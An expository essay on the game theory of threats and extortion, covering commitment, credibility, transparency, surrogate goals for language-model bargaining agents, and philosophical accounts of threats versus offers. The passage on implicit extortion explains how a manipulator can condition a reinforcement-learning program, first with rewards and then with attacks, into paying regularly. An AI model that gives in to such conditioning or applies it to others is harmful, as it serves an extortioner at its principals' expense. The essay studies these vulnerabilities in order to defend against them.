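# Can a transparent decision procedure protect an agent from threats to what it cares about?

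## The basic threat game

Threats are one of the older subjects in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a threat, one party announces that it will harm another, at some loss to itself, unless the other meets a demand. Threats are a particular problem for an agent (a person, an organisation or a program that makes choices) that cares how much there is of something in the world, because anyone able to destroy or create that thing can put pressure on the agent. One proposed protection is for the agent to let others see how it decides, so that they can work out beforehand that threatening it would not benefit them. Whether this can work depends on what makes threats effective, which can be worked out using a game with four outcomes.

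Suppose a landowner has an old wood that a conservation trust wants to keep standing. The timber would not cover the cost of felling, so the landowner would ordinarily leave the trees alone. But the landowner (the threatener) can demand a payment of p = 10 from the trust (the target) and threaten to fell the wood if the trust refuses. Felling would harm the trust by h = 100 and leave the landowner worse off by c = 20. These numbers are utilities, which measure how much each side wants or dreads an outcome. Zero is the baseline, what would have happened without any threat.

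| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; the target pays | 10 | −10 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener carries it out | −20 | −100 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener drops it | 0 | 0 |

### Solving the game backwards

The threatener moves first, the target responds, and the threatener moves last. The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* presents as a mechanical procedure. The analyst starts at the last choice, finds what the player there would do, replaces that choice with the result, and steps back to the choice before it.

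After a refusal, the landowner can fell the wood and end at −20 or drop the matter and end at 0, so it drops the matter. The trust can foresee this, so it compares −10 for paying with 0 for refusing, and refuses. At the first step, then, the landowner expects 0 whether it threatens or keeps quiet, and if a threat costs any money at all, it has a reason to keep quiet. The harm of 100 doesn't affect this reasoning, and neither would a harm of 1,000.

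Such a threat isn't credible, because the target has no reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, took this as the distinctive feature of the threats that interested him. The threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it. But it may have an incentive to bind itself in advance, since it gets what it wants from the threat itself and never has to carry out a threat that succeeds.

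Now suppose the landowner makes a commitment, an arrangement under which a refusal leads to felling whatever the landowner would prefer by then. The trust compares −10 with −100 and pays, so the landowner collects 10. The landowner has gained by giving up an option. This is the paradox Schelling built the essay on: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

A target that believes a threat compares h with p, so the landowner's own cost did not affect that result. Had felling cost the landowner 2,000, a trust that believed in the commitment would still have compared −10 with −100. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which reprinted the essay, disputes the view of the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling replied with two payoff tables, one of which gives the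 threatener a much larger loss than the other. A target that believes the threat gives way in both, because its own order of preferences is the same. Schelling's essay had already given the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one, which may succeed if the other driver believes the threat. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes on deterrence, also rejects judging a threat's credibility by which side it would hurt more.

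### Ways of binding oneself

Commitment is easy to assume in a model but harder to achieve in practice. One way the landowner could commit is to sign a contract to pay a third party 25 if it backs down after a refusal. Backing down would then give it −25 and felling −20, so it would fell. A penalty of 15 would not work, because backing down would give it −15, which is still better than −20, and the trust could work this out. In this game the penalty has to exceed c, and Schelling worked through examples in which the only thing preventing a player from using a threat is the lack of a large enough penalty.

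Other devices in Schelling's essay include staking a reputation on going through with the threat, handing the matter to an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, and driving too fast to stop. Slantchev sorts such devices into those that reduce freedom of action, those that change later payoffs and those that work on risk. Seeming a little mad also helps. Schelling's example is a caller who promises to stab himself on the porch unless the householder hands over $10, and whose chances improve if his eyes are bloodshot. (The trick also needs a householder who minds about the stabbing; how much the target cares sets how far others can push it.)

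Most of these devices have loopholes. The trust could offer the third party a small sum to release the landowner from the contract. Once a threat has failed, both sides would prefer to drop the commitment, because carrying out the threat would change their payoffs from (0, 0) to (−20, −100). A target who can see a loophole will expect the threatener to use it. Schelling therefore advised threateners to leave as little as possible to judgment by tying the threat to visible acts and exact limits, even arbitrary ones.

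### When the target commits first

The trust can use the same tactic. Suppose its founding deed forbids any payment to anyone who threatens a wood, the trustees cannot amend the deed, and the landowner has read it. A committed threat now leads to a certain −20 for the landowner, and silence leads to 0, so the landowner makes no threat. The trust keeps both its money and its trees. It loses nothing by having the deed, because the situation the deed governs never arises.

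Schelling observed that a target should show obstinacy before the threatener has committed itself, and that being out of town when the messenger arrives does not help if the threat is already fixed. A deed that the landowner has not seen does not help either. The landowner commits itself, the trust cannot pay, and they end at (−20, −100), the worst outcome in the table for both. This can also happen if each commits itself while the other's notice is still in the post.

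The deed is an example of a policy, a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might face. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a program that gives a player's action at every point where the player might have to choose. A threat is also a policy. Schelling describes it as fixing a course of reaction, unlike an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action. A decision procedure is the underlying method by which an agent gets from its situation to a choice. It can be a piece of software, a committee's rules or a habit of reasoning.

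If each side picks a policy, the game has two Nash equilibria, which are results where neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. In one, the landowner threatens to fell the trees and would do it if the trust refused to pay, and the trust pays. In the other, the trust would refuse, and the landowner makes no threat. The payoffs don't favour either one. The result depends on who commits first and who knows about it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that examples like this changed game theory. John von Neumann had reduced every game to a single simultaneous choice of policies, and Schelling's examples showed how much that reduction hid about timing and information.

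### The break-even point

So far the target's response has been certain. In practice, the threatener may misjudge what the target wants, its message may not arrive, or the target may have committed itself without the threatener's knowledge. The usual way to handle this uncertainty is to calculate expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

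Let q be the probability that the target concedes to a committed threat. The threatener gains p with probability q and loses c with probability 1 − q, so the threat is worth making only if

q × p − (1 − q) × c > 0, which rearranges to q > c / (p + c).

With p = 10 and c = 20, the landowner breaks even if the trust concedes with probability 20/30, or 2/3. If the trust concedes nine times in ten, a threat is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to the landowner. If it concedes half the time, a threat is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and a landowner that knows this will not make one. Schelling worked from the probability of failure and reached the same condition, that the odds of success must exceed the ratio of the loss to the gain, which here is 2 to 1.

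The formula does not include the harm h, which affects the threatener's prospects only through q, since a target with more to lose is presumably more likely to pay. The formula does include the size of the demand. A landowner who asks for 40 breaks even at a concession rate of 1/3, so a threat with a larger demand can fail more often without losing money on average, provided the larger demand does not itself make the target less likely to pay.

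The figure of 2/3 also assumes that harm always follows a refusal. Schelling noticed that a threatener can often do better by threatening only a risk of harm. A trust facing a 10 per cent risk of losing 100 expects to lose 10, the same amount it would pay to be safe, so any risk a little above 10 per cent gives it a reason to pay. The landowner then loses about 2 on average after a refusal instead of 20, and the break-even point falls to about 2/12, or 1/6. This calculation assumes that the smaller threat is as likely to succeed as the larger one, which Schelling called a special assumption. Where targets differ in what they fear, a larger risk would sway more of them. Still, a target that relies on the threatener's losses for protection has to consider the threat that would move it at the least loss to the threatener, and that loss may be well below the one in the table.

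### What others can see

A threatener therefore most wants to know q, which depends on the target's decision procedure. An agent is transparent to the extent that others can inspect that procedure or reliably predict its results.

The weakest way for the trust to convince others that it never pays is to announce it, because a trust that would pay can just as easily say the same. Schelling's remedy was to replace talk with moves that visibly give something up or close off options, as the deed does.

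A track record is better evidence, because the target gave something up each time it refused. It also gives the target a motive to go on refusing, just as a firm may refuse to settle one claim because settling would invite many more. Schelling pointed out that this works only if others can learn both the demand and the outcome. It also fails in theory if everyone knows which encounter will be the last. The target then has no reputation to protect in that encounter, so refusing in the one before can't help it later, and by backward induction the same holds for every earlier encounter. Game theorists call this the chain store paradox. They consider it a paradox because real firms do seem to profit from a reputation for toughness.

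Prediction does not require a history of threats. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A being that is very good at predicting choices has put $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to leave the open one, and nothing otherwise. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) treats this as a problem of commitment. In its model, the agent should take only the closed box if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the being will learn its choice before the contents are final. Philosophers dispute whether a model in which the being can act after the choice is still Newcomb's problem. In every version, though, how an agent is disposed to choose can affect the situation it faces, and the same is true of threats, since a landowner who can predict a refusal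 never writes the letter.

A program is most transparent when others can read its source code. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, notes that programs can be open to one another in a way that humans cannot. Researchers study this using program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends these games to partial knowledge. In its model, each program receives a belief, which assigns probabilities to the programs its opponent might have submitted. With full transparency, the belief identifies the opponent's actual program, while with no transparency it is the same whatever the opponent submitted, and the game becomes an ordinary one. Intermediate cases include questioning an AI model without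 access to its internals, or knowing only which family of models it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues also count company bylaws and national constitutions as programs, so the trust's deed would qualify too.

In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would gain if both cooperated. This result does not carry over directly to threats, because a threatener that can run the target's program in advance can also find out which targets would give in. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues in which the ability to simulate other agents sometimes left the players worse off, because it made new threats possible. Transparency therefore protects a target only if its procedure leads it to refuse. Reading a procedure also helps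 little if its owner can replace it the next day.

### What it means to resist

"Resistant to threats" can mean that nobody makes a threat, that the target concedes nothing, or that the target suffers no harm. Only the top row of the table meets all three conditions. If the trust pays, it keeps its trees but loses 10. If it refuses and the landowner is committed, it concedes nothing but loses 100. If it refuses and the landowner is bluffing, it loses nothing but has still been threatened.

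The main defences differ in what they prevent. A policy of refusal always prevents concession, but it prevents threats, and so the threatened harm, only when threateners can see the policy and respond to it in time. A policy of conceding with a fixed probability below the threatener's break-even point is meant to make threats unprofitable. If a threat is made anyway, the target will sometimes concede and sometimes suffer the harm.

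A surrogate goal is meant to achieve only the third aim. It is an extra goal that attracts threats but has no value to the person the agent acts for. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and if she believes the instruction, she is as likely to drive Bob out as before. But if the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, the advertisements never run. In the running game, the third line of the table would change from (−20, −100) to (−20, 0), where the target's payoff counts only what Bob himself loses.

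## Why caring about outcomes gives threats their force

These defences all interfere with the same reasoning, which starts with an agent caring about something and ends with the agent giving in to whoever can damage that thing. The reasoning has four premises.

| Premise | In the case of the wood | Ways to make the premise false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ranks outcomes by how much of some quantity they contain | The trust wants old trees to stay standing | Care less about the quantity, or follow rules about one's own acts instead |
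| Another agent can change that quantity cheaply | The landowner can fell the wood at a loss of 20 | Guard the thing, or buy it |
| At each moment, the agent picks the best outcome still available | Faced with a threat it believes, the trust prefers −10 to −100 | Follow a policy of refusing, or of conceding only part of the time |
| The other agent knows all this | The landowner has read the trust's charter | Hide what one cares about |

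If all four premises are true and the target believes the threat, the threatener can extract a payment. The target pays without making any mistake, because by then paying is the best thing it can do for what it cares about. A surrogate goal leaves all four premises true and changes only what the threatener destroys if the target refuses.

Transparency makes the last premise true automatically, so a transparent agent has to make one of the other premises false.

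In *Moral Coercion*, Bazargan (2014) describes this kind of pressure as "hacking" a person's aims, which means putting her in a position where she would achieve her goals better if she did not have them. An adulterer who did not mind exposure would have nothing to fear from a blackmailer. Likewise, if the trust did not care about the wood, the landowner would have no reason to fell it.

### How likely a threat has to be

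Victims are rarely certain that a threatener would carry out the threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, described a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or not. He used the term "critical risk" for the probability of punishment above which the victim does better to comply.

Paying costs the target p for certain. Refusing costs h with probability r, the chance that the threatener carries out the threat, and otherwise costs nothing. The target therefore does better to pay when

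r × h > p, which rearranges to r > p / h.

The mathematician Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, works through a case in which the target loses 20 by complying and 100 if punished, so the critical risk is 1/5. For the trust it is 10/100, or 10 per cent. Now suppose the wood matters to the trust a hundred times as much, so h = 10,000, while the payment still costs it 10. The critical risk falls to 0.1 per cent, so the trust would pay even if it thought the threat was 99.8 per cent likely to be a bluff.

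Backward induction is therefore less reassuring than it seemed. For a trust that cares this much, refusing is the better choice only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that an uncommitted landowner would back down, so a slight suspicion that the landowner is irrational would be enough to make the trust pay.

Greater concern also reduces what the landowner stands to lose by making a threat. If it can threaten a risk of felling just above 0.1 per cent, it expects to lose only about 0.02 when the trust refuses. It then breaks even at a concession rate of 0.02/10.02, or about once in 500 encounters, and profits at any higher rate. With h = 100, the smallest effective threat needed a concession rate of about 1 in 6 to break even.

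Ellsberg's opening example was the robbery of a New York bank teller in December 1958. A woman passed him a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid and that two men with her would shoot somebody. He gave her $3,420. As Casselman explains, the teller had to weigh how bad the punishment would be and how likely it was, so the threat could work without convincing him that the glass held acid.

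The critical risk is a ratio, however, which falls as the target cares more about what is under threat and rises as it cares more about what the threatener demands. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used this to explain why American threats succeeded against the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but failed against North Vietnam in 1964–65. The Soviet leaders could remove their missiles without endangering their regime. Many American officials thought North Vietnam's stakes were similarly limited, but Ellsberg thought they were wrong. North Vietnam's critical risk seemed much higher than the Soviet Union's, the risk it actually perceived seemed much lower, and the United States could do little to change either.

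If the threat and the demand concern the same thing, how much the agent cares about that thing cancels out. Suppose someone threatens to fell five trees elsewhere unless the trust fells one similar tree of its own. The critical risk is 1/5 whether the trust is mildly fond of trees or devoted to them.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* also points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 can cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages others to make threats. If the trust expects one payment of 10 to bring four more demands of the same size, giving in really costs 50, and at h = 100 the critical risk rises from 10 to 50 per cent. An agent that thinks ahead will therefore resist some threats that a short-sighted one would give in to. But at h = 10,000 the extra cost raises the critical risk only to 0.5 per cent, and there is no extra cost if nobody else will ever learn of the payment.

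### Threats against someone who cares about everyone

Anyone can threaten a person who cares about everybody's well-being, because anyone can threaten to injure themselves, whereas threatening a conservation trust requires access to the woodland it protects. This makes threats a problem for utilitarianism, the moral theory on which right and wrong depend on total well-being. Under its simplest form, act utilitarianism, a person ought to do whatever would produce the most well-being on each occasion.

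*Bentham's Mugging* (Gustafsson, 2022) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger tells Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, that he will cut off his own finger unless Bentham gives him ten pounds. The mugger believes in keeping his word, so he will carry out the threat. When Bentham worries that paying would encourage copycats, the mugger promises to keep the transaction secret and adds a second finger to the threat. Bentham pays. By their next meeting, Bentham has stopped wearing his utilitarian badge in public because it was costing him too much money.

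Bentham later tries to change what he cares about. He decides that saving people from harm will not count if they can still save themselves. This deals with the original threat, because the mugger can keep his own finger. The mugger then makes an unalterable arrangement with a thug, who will cut off the finger unless Bentham pays. The mugger can no longer prevent the injury, so saving him from it counts again. Bentham could block this threat too by ignoring harms that people could have avoided earlier, but he is unwilling to, because he would then have to ignore someone drowning in a pond they had entered freely.

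Bentham's final version of utilitarianism excludes any act that would leave him open to "blatant muggings, threats, or blackmail". The mugger objects that this is ad hoc and that Bentham cannot say what a mugging is. Bentham replies that he knows one when he sees one. The exclusion saves him money, but another agent could not use it to predict which requests he would refuse, so it could not easily serve as a transparent policy.

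Ignoring threats of self-harm can also mean ignoring people with a just complaint. Lai (2026), in *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance*, accepts that a mere threat does not usually make the target responsible for harm the threatener does to himself. People are generally responsible for their own well-being when they can look after it without an unreasonable burden. But resisters sometimes threaten self-harm to protest injustice, and Lai argues that the injustice itself may impose such a burden. The target may also have already had a duty to do what the protesters demand. In those cases, the target can share responsibility for the harm that follows a refusal.

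### Caring less

The most direct way to escape pressure is to stop caring about what is threatened, or at least to stop acting on that concern. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which he called Schelling's answer to armed robbery. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold, threatening to shoot his children one by one. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may still kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car.

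The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber he loves his children and so would like them killed. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. The robber can no longer coerce him with threats and has little to gain by staying. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

The drug works because the robber can see its effects and can still change his plans. If the robber had bound himself to shoot after any refusal, the drug would not have saved the children. Parfit also mentions the risk that the drugged man will hurt himself or his children before the police come. And in this state, the man would be no better at responding to a chance of rescue than to threats.

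A milder version is to lower the value placed on whatever is under threat. If the trust valued the wood at 9 instead of 100, p/h would be greater than 1, and no threat to fell it could extract 10. But the trust would also refuse to spend 10 on a firebreak that was certain to save the wood from burning. The fire isn't responding to the trust's preferences, so caring less gives no protection against it. A permanent change of this kind protects the trust's money by abandoning the purpose the money was for. (A designer could instead add a preference, such as pride or vengefulness, that makes paying unpleasant and leaves the concern for the wood intact.)

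### Following rules instead of pursuing goals

An agent can also give up ranking outcomes and instead follow rules about its own actions. Suppose someone threatens to kill five people unless the agent kills one. An agent whose goal is that as few people as possible die by violence will kill the one, because the alternative is five deaths. An agent that follows the rule "do not kill" will refuse, no matter how many people are threatened. A threatener who knows about the rule has nothing to gain by making this demand.

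But if the threatener is committed and doesn't know about the rule, five people die instead of one. In Bazargan's starker example, a hostage-taker will kill fifty people unless the target kills one innocent person she has a grudge against. Few people would say the fifty count for nothing, but a rule with no exceptions treats them that way at the moment of choice.

The philosopher Bernard Williams made the case for such rules in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). He imagined Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the chance to shoot one villager himself so that the others go free. If Jim declines, the captain will have all twenty shot. A utilitarian would say that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thought this might well be the right answer, but not obviously so, because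 utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he or she does.

Jim's case differs from extortion because the captain was going to shoot the villagers whether or not Jim turned up. Jim's willingness to kill did not put them in danger, and a known rule against killing would not have protected them. If Jim follows the rule, he fails to save nineteen villagers and deters nobody. In the hostage case, the hostage-taker seized her prisoners because she expected the target to care about them, so a known rule might have kept them safe. "Do not kill" applies equally to both cases, so an agent that adopts it for protection against threats will also fail to save people in cases like Jim's, where there is no threat to deter.

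Rules of this kind have two loopholes. First, a threatener can demand something the rule permits. An agent that will never kill may still hand over money to save five lives, and a trust that will never fell a tree may still pay the landowner. To close this loophole, the rule has to forbid giving in to threats as such, which makes it a policy of refusal.

The other loophole appears if the agent tries to minimize how often it breaks the rule. An agent that wants to kill as few people as possible *itself* still has a goal that others can help or hinder. Bazargan describes a bomb-maker who has negligently lost a bomb in a populated area. A villain knows where it is but will tell him only if he first kills the villain's enemy. A bomb-maker who wanted to minimize his own killings would obey, because killing one person is fewer than the many his bomb would kill. The rule protects him only if it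 forbids him to kill now, even when that would reduce the total number of people he kills.

### Rules that many targets share

Rule utilitarianism tries to keep some of the benefits of both approaches. It says people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone, or nearly everyone, accepted them. Gustafsson's Bentham tries a version that looks for the best combination of everybody's acts. In that combination the mugger keeps his fingers and Bentham keeps his money, so Bentham need not pay. The mugger then asks for ten pounds to take a course that would turn him into an effective altruist. The best combination now includes Bentham paying and the mugger taking the course. This version protects Bentham from the threat but leaves him open to a swindle, because the mugger would in fact keep the money and the theory considers only what he could do.

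Sunstein (2026), in *Act Utilitarianism, Rule Utilitarianism, Rebellion, Resistance*, applies the same theories to the Trump administration's actions in 2025 against American law firms, universities and others, which he discusses as cases of extortion. He argues that the resulting disputes put act utilitarianism "on trial", because people who decide by looking at likely consequences may produce bad ones. Rule utilitarianism, or a moral commitment that disregards consequences, may be needed to solve a collective action problem.

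An earlier essay, *Is Resistance Futile?* (Sunstein 2025), works through the calculation such an institution might make. A law firm facing an executive order that could ruin it might have an 80 per cent chance of winning in court, and a university facing the loss of federal funds might have a 90 per cent chance. Even if the institution wins, it might gain a powerful enemy who looks for other ways to hurt it. Giving in is also risky, because further demands may follow. The case for giving in may be strong if the first demand is fairly harmless, but it weakens as the demand comes closer to what defines the institution, such as control over hiring or the curriculum.

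With the payoffs of the landowner game, one institution's refusal may achieve little. Suppose a threatener faces ten firms that it can't tell apart, and eight of them would pay. Its average threat earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If one of the eight refuses instead, the average falls to 1, so the threats continue and that firm loses 100 instead of 10. If two of the eight refuse, the average falls to −2, and a threatener that knows this will stop. Each firm may do better by paying when it considers only its own choice, although all ten would be safe if two more refused. A shared rule could produce enough refusals, provided the threatener learned of it in time.

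The example assumes that the threatener loses something by punishing a firm. If a government loses nothing by punishing an opponent, c is zero and threats remain profitable as long as anybody gives in. Sunstein does not promise that rules will work. He discusses German physicists under Nazism, most of whom stayed silent because they saw open protest as close to suicide. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled Germans asking what good their opposition would do and deciding that it would only lose them influence. He said this was why he concluded in 1931 that Hitler would come to power. Sunstein thinks collective resistance might have achieved something but might also have failed.

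### Pressure without a stated threat

In all these cases, the target knows or can work out that someone is pressuring it. But an agent that learns from experience can give in without knowing this. In *Implicit extortion*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a manipulator who never announces a threat but does something harmful whenever the target fails to act as the manipulator wants. The target eventually learns that acting otherwise goes badly.

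Christiano is mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error so that they come to repeat whatever has earned them reward. Suppose a manipulator asks such a program for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack on any day the program does not pay. A person would recognise this as extortion, but the program may just learn that paying earns the most reward.

The manipulator's costs depend on how often the program experiments. Christiano supposes that the program pays $100 nine times out of ten and tries something else the tenth time, and that an attack costs the manipulator $500 and the target $150. Over ten requests, the manipulator collects $900, spends $500 on one attack and keeps $400. The program has no reason to change, because refusing costs it $150 and paying costs it $100. By the break-even formula, the manipulator profits when the concession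 rate is above 500/600, or about 83 per cent, and here it is 90 per cent. Christiano considers one experiment in ten a high rate for complex decisions, and a program that experimented less would cost the manipulator less to exploit.

Punishing a program that rarely pays would be expensive, so the manipulator can begin with rewards. It might send back $20 every time the program sends $10. Once the program pays regularly, the manipulator can gradually reduce the reward while increasing the penalty for not paying. To the program, the advantage of paying is the same whether it comes from a reward or from avoiding a penalty.

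The program is unlikely to learn to stop paying. Being known to pay eventually hurts it by attracting more manipulation, but this happens more slowly than the program adjusts its behaviour, so it cannot trace the damage back to the payments. A program that builds a model of its surroundings has the same problem if the model contains only the fact that not paying causes attacks. People and organisations can make this mistake too, for example when a firm drops a practice because it has always turned out badly and nobody knows why. But if they refused to act on patterns they can't explain, they would lose the use of much valuable knowledge.

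A better decision theory helps only if the agent can tell when it is being manipulated. Christiano imagines a manipulator who runs a grassroots smear campaign every time a company changes its product. The company may be unable to distinguish the campaign from complaints by customers who dislike change, so it would not know whether to apply a policy of refusing threats. He sees no simple remedy and recommends working out case by case who might want to manipulate an agent and what leverage they have.

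## Telling a threat from an offer, a warning or an accident

Christiano's company had no chance to refuse, because it could not tell that the smear campaign was a threat. An open demand can also be hard to classify. Suppose the landowner writes to the conservation trust, asking for 10 and saying it will otherwise fell the wood. If the landowner has no use for the timber, it would have had no reason to write had it known that the trust would refuse. But if the landowner has found a timber buyer and would gain 8 by felling, it will fell the wood after a refusal whatever the trust's policy is, and the trust will lose a wood worth 100 that it could have kept for 10.

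An agent that refuses threats and accepts trades therefore has to sort proposals before it responds to them. Oesterheld and colleagues made this a separate step in one of their language-model agents. They first ask the model whether a scenario contains the kind of threat that the surrogate goal should attract. If the model answers no, the agent responds as it would without the surrogate goal.

Five cases are useful for testing a rule that separates threats from offers, warnings and accidents. A photographer will send compromising pictures of a couple to a newspaper unless the couple pays. A landlord will evict a tenant who stops paying rent. A seller will walk away unless the buyer meets the price. The state will imprison anyone who steals. A boulder will hit a car unless the driver swerves. Most people would want an agent to refuse the photographer but to pay its rent, buy what it needs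 and swerve. It is less obvious whether the agent should regard the law as a threat.

The wording of a proposal doesn't show whether it is a threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, threats and offers share one logical form, in which one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), a coding rule for messages between bargaining agents counts "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" as a threat. An aggressive tone is not enough, and a remark that talks may break down counts only if the speaker uses it as leverage. This rule separates pressure from information, but it doesn't distinguish the landowner who has a timber buyer from the one who has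 none, since both could send the same letter as leverage.

### Worse off than what?

Philosophers have mostly distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, an approach that goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). A proposal gives the recipient two possible outcomes, one if she complies and one if she refuses. It is a threat if the outcome she likes less is worse for her than the baseline, and otherwise it is an offer. A robber who would hurt a passer-by for keeping her valuables is making a threat, because she would normally keep them and come to no harm. A travel agent is making an offer, because a customer who doesn't pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one.

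Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This phrase is ambiguous because what people expect to happen can differ from what they morally expect of one another. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is predictive, because the slave would otherwise be beaten as usual, but a threat if the baseline is moral, because nobody should be beating him at all.

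Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so he faces a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. On the moral baseline, the dealer would perhaps sell nothing, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so the new condition is a threat.

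The philosopher Michael Gorr objected that if the recipient's preference matters when the baselines disagree, it should also matter when they agree. But workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, and customers would like free electricity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Gorr's proposal would count sacking a shirker or cutting off a customer who never pays as a threat. It would also count the landlord's eviction notice as a threat.

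Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline. In his account, a proposal coerces someone if the proposer would make her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a teaching handout on Wertheimer, describes a man who will rescue a drowning swimmer only for $10,000. This is an offer on a statistical baseline, because the swimmer would otherwise drown, but it is a threat on the moral baseline if the man has a duty to rescue him.

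A moral baseline can miss real threats and can also treat warnings as threats. A photographer who took his pictures lawfully and is free to publish them threatens nothing that the couple have a right to prevent, so his blackmail would not count as a threat. Suppose, though, that the landowner with the timber buyer once promised the village never to fell the wood. Its letter would then count as a threat, because felling would break the promise, but if the trust refused for that reason, the landowner would fell the wood anyway. Elhauge's main objection in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016) is that a refusal based on what the other party ought to do does not make that party do it.

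Predictive baselines have trouble with changing circumstances. Another handout, *Coercion* (2026), reports an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making a poorer offer. The slave case points to a more serious weakness. Someone who does harm regularly makes the harm normal, so a landowner who felled an acre every month could present a demand for money as an offer to stop.

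David Zimmerman's proposal deals with some of these cases. He imagines an employer who stops anyone from building a boat and then offers starvation wages to a person stranded on an island. The wages are better than nothing, but Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive because the worker could have done better without the employer's interference. Someone applying this standard has to know what the employer did before making the offer.

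### What would have happened if nobody could make threats

Elhauge, a law professor, sought to explain why courts enforce some agreements made under pressure and not others, when the threatened action is itself lawful. Under his test, a threat is *contrived* if the threatened action would not have occurred if making threats had been impossible. If the action would have occurred anyway, the message is an *uncontrived warning*, which can only help the two parties because it gives them a chance to agree on something both prefer.

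Elhauge's leading example is a case from 1902. Fishermen had agreed to work a season in Alaska for $50 plus two cents a salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the fixed pay to $100. The company agreed because it could not find replacements in time for the short season, but the court refused to enforce the new terms. If the fishermen had stopped, they would have lost their wages and had to pay for their own passage home, so they would have kept fishing if they had been unable to make the threat. Elhauge then supposes that another firm in Alaska had offered them $90. In that case they would have left whether or not they could tell the company first, and the company would have been glad of the chance to pay them $100.

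The test works well for several of the five cases. The boulder would have rolled anyway. A landlord who could not send notices would still want to replace a tenant who didn't pay. A seller who could not bargain would sell to someone else at the market price, however badly this buyer needed the goods. Elhauge applies the same reasoning even to a 1942 loan in Greece, in which a woman promised to pay $2,000 after the war for drachmae worth about $25. The lender would probably not have lent on easier terms, and there was no evidence that the rate was above the wartime market. By contrast, a doctor who demands $1 billion to save Bill Gates's life is making a contrived threat, because she would otherwise have treated him for her usual fee.

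Someone who makes a contrived threat may prefer to carry it out. Suppose the landowner signs a felling contract with a sawmill. Breaking the contract would cost the landowner 25, but it lapses if the trust pays. Felling now costs 20 and not felling costs 25, so the landowner would rather fell by the time it writes to the trust. Schelling defined a warning by what the threatener would want to do just before speaking, so the letter is a warning under his definition. Under Elhauge's test it is still a threat, because the landowner would not have signed the contract if it had been unable to threaten anyone.

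One message can also be partly a warning and partly a threat. Elhauge discusses a supplier whose metal costs have risen and who refuses to deliver castings at the agreed 50 cents. Rivals facing the same costs charge 55 cents. A refusal to deliver for less than 55 may be a genuine warning, but a refusal to deliver for less than 75 is contrived. Likewise, if there is a 30 per cent chance that the landowner will fell the wood for its own reasons, it gives a warning if it writes that the chance is 30 per cent, but makes a threat if it writes that it will certainly fell the wood.

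The test does not settle cases where the goods are worth more to this buyer than to anyone else and the buyer can find nothing as good elsewhere. Each side would accept a worse price if it could not hold out for a better one, so any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum depends on contrived threats by both. Elhauge concludes that courts should enforce whatever price the two agree on. An agent deciding how hard to bargain needs a separate rule for dividing the gains fairly.

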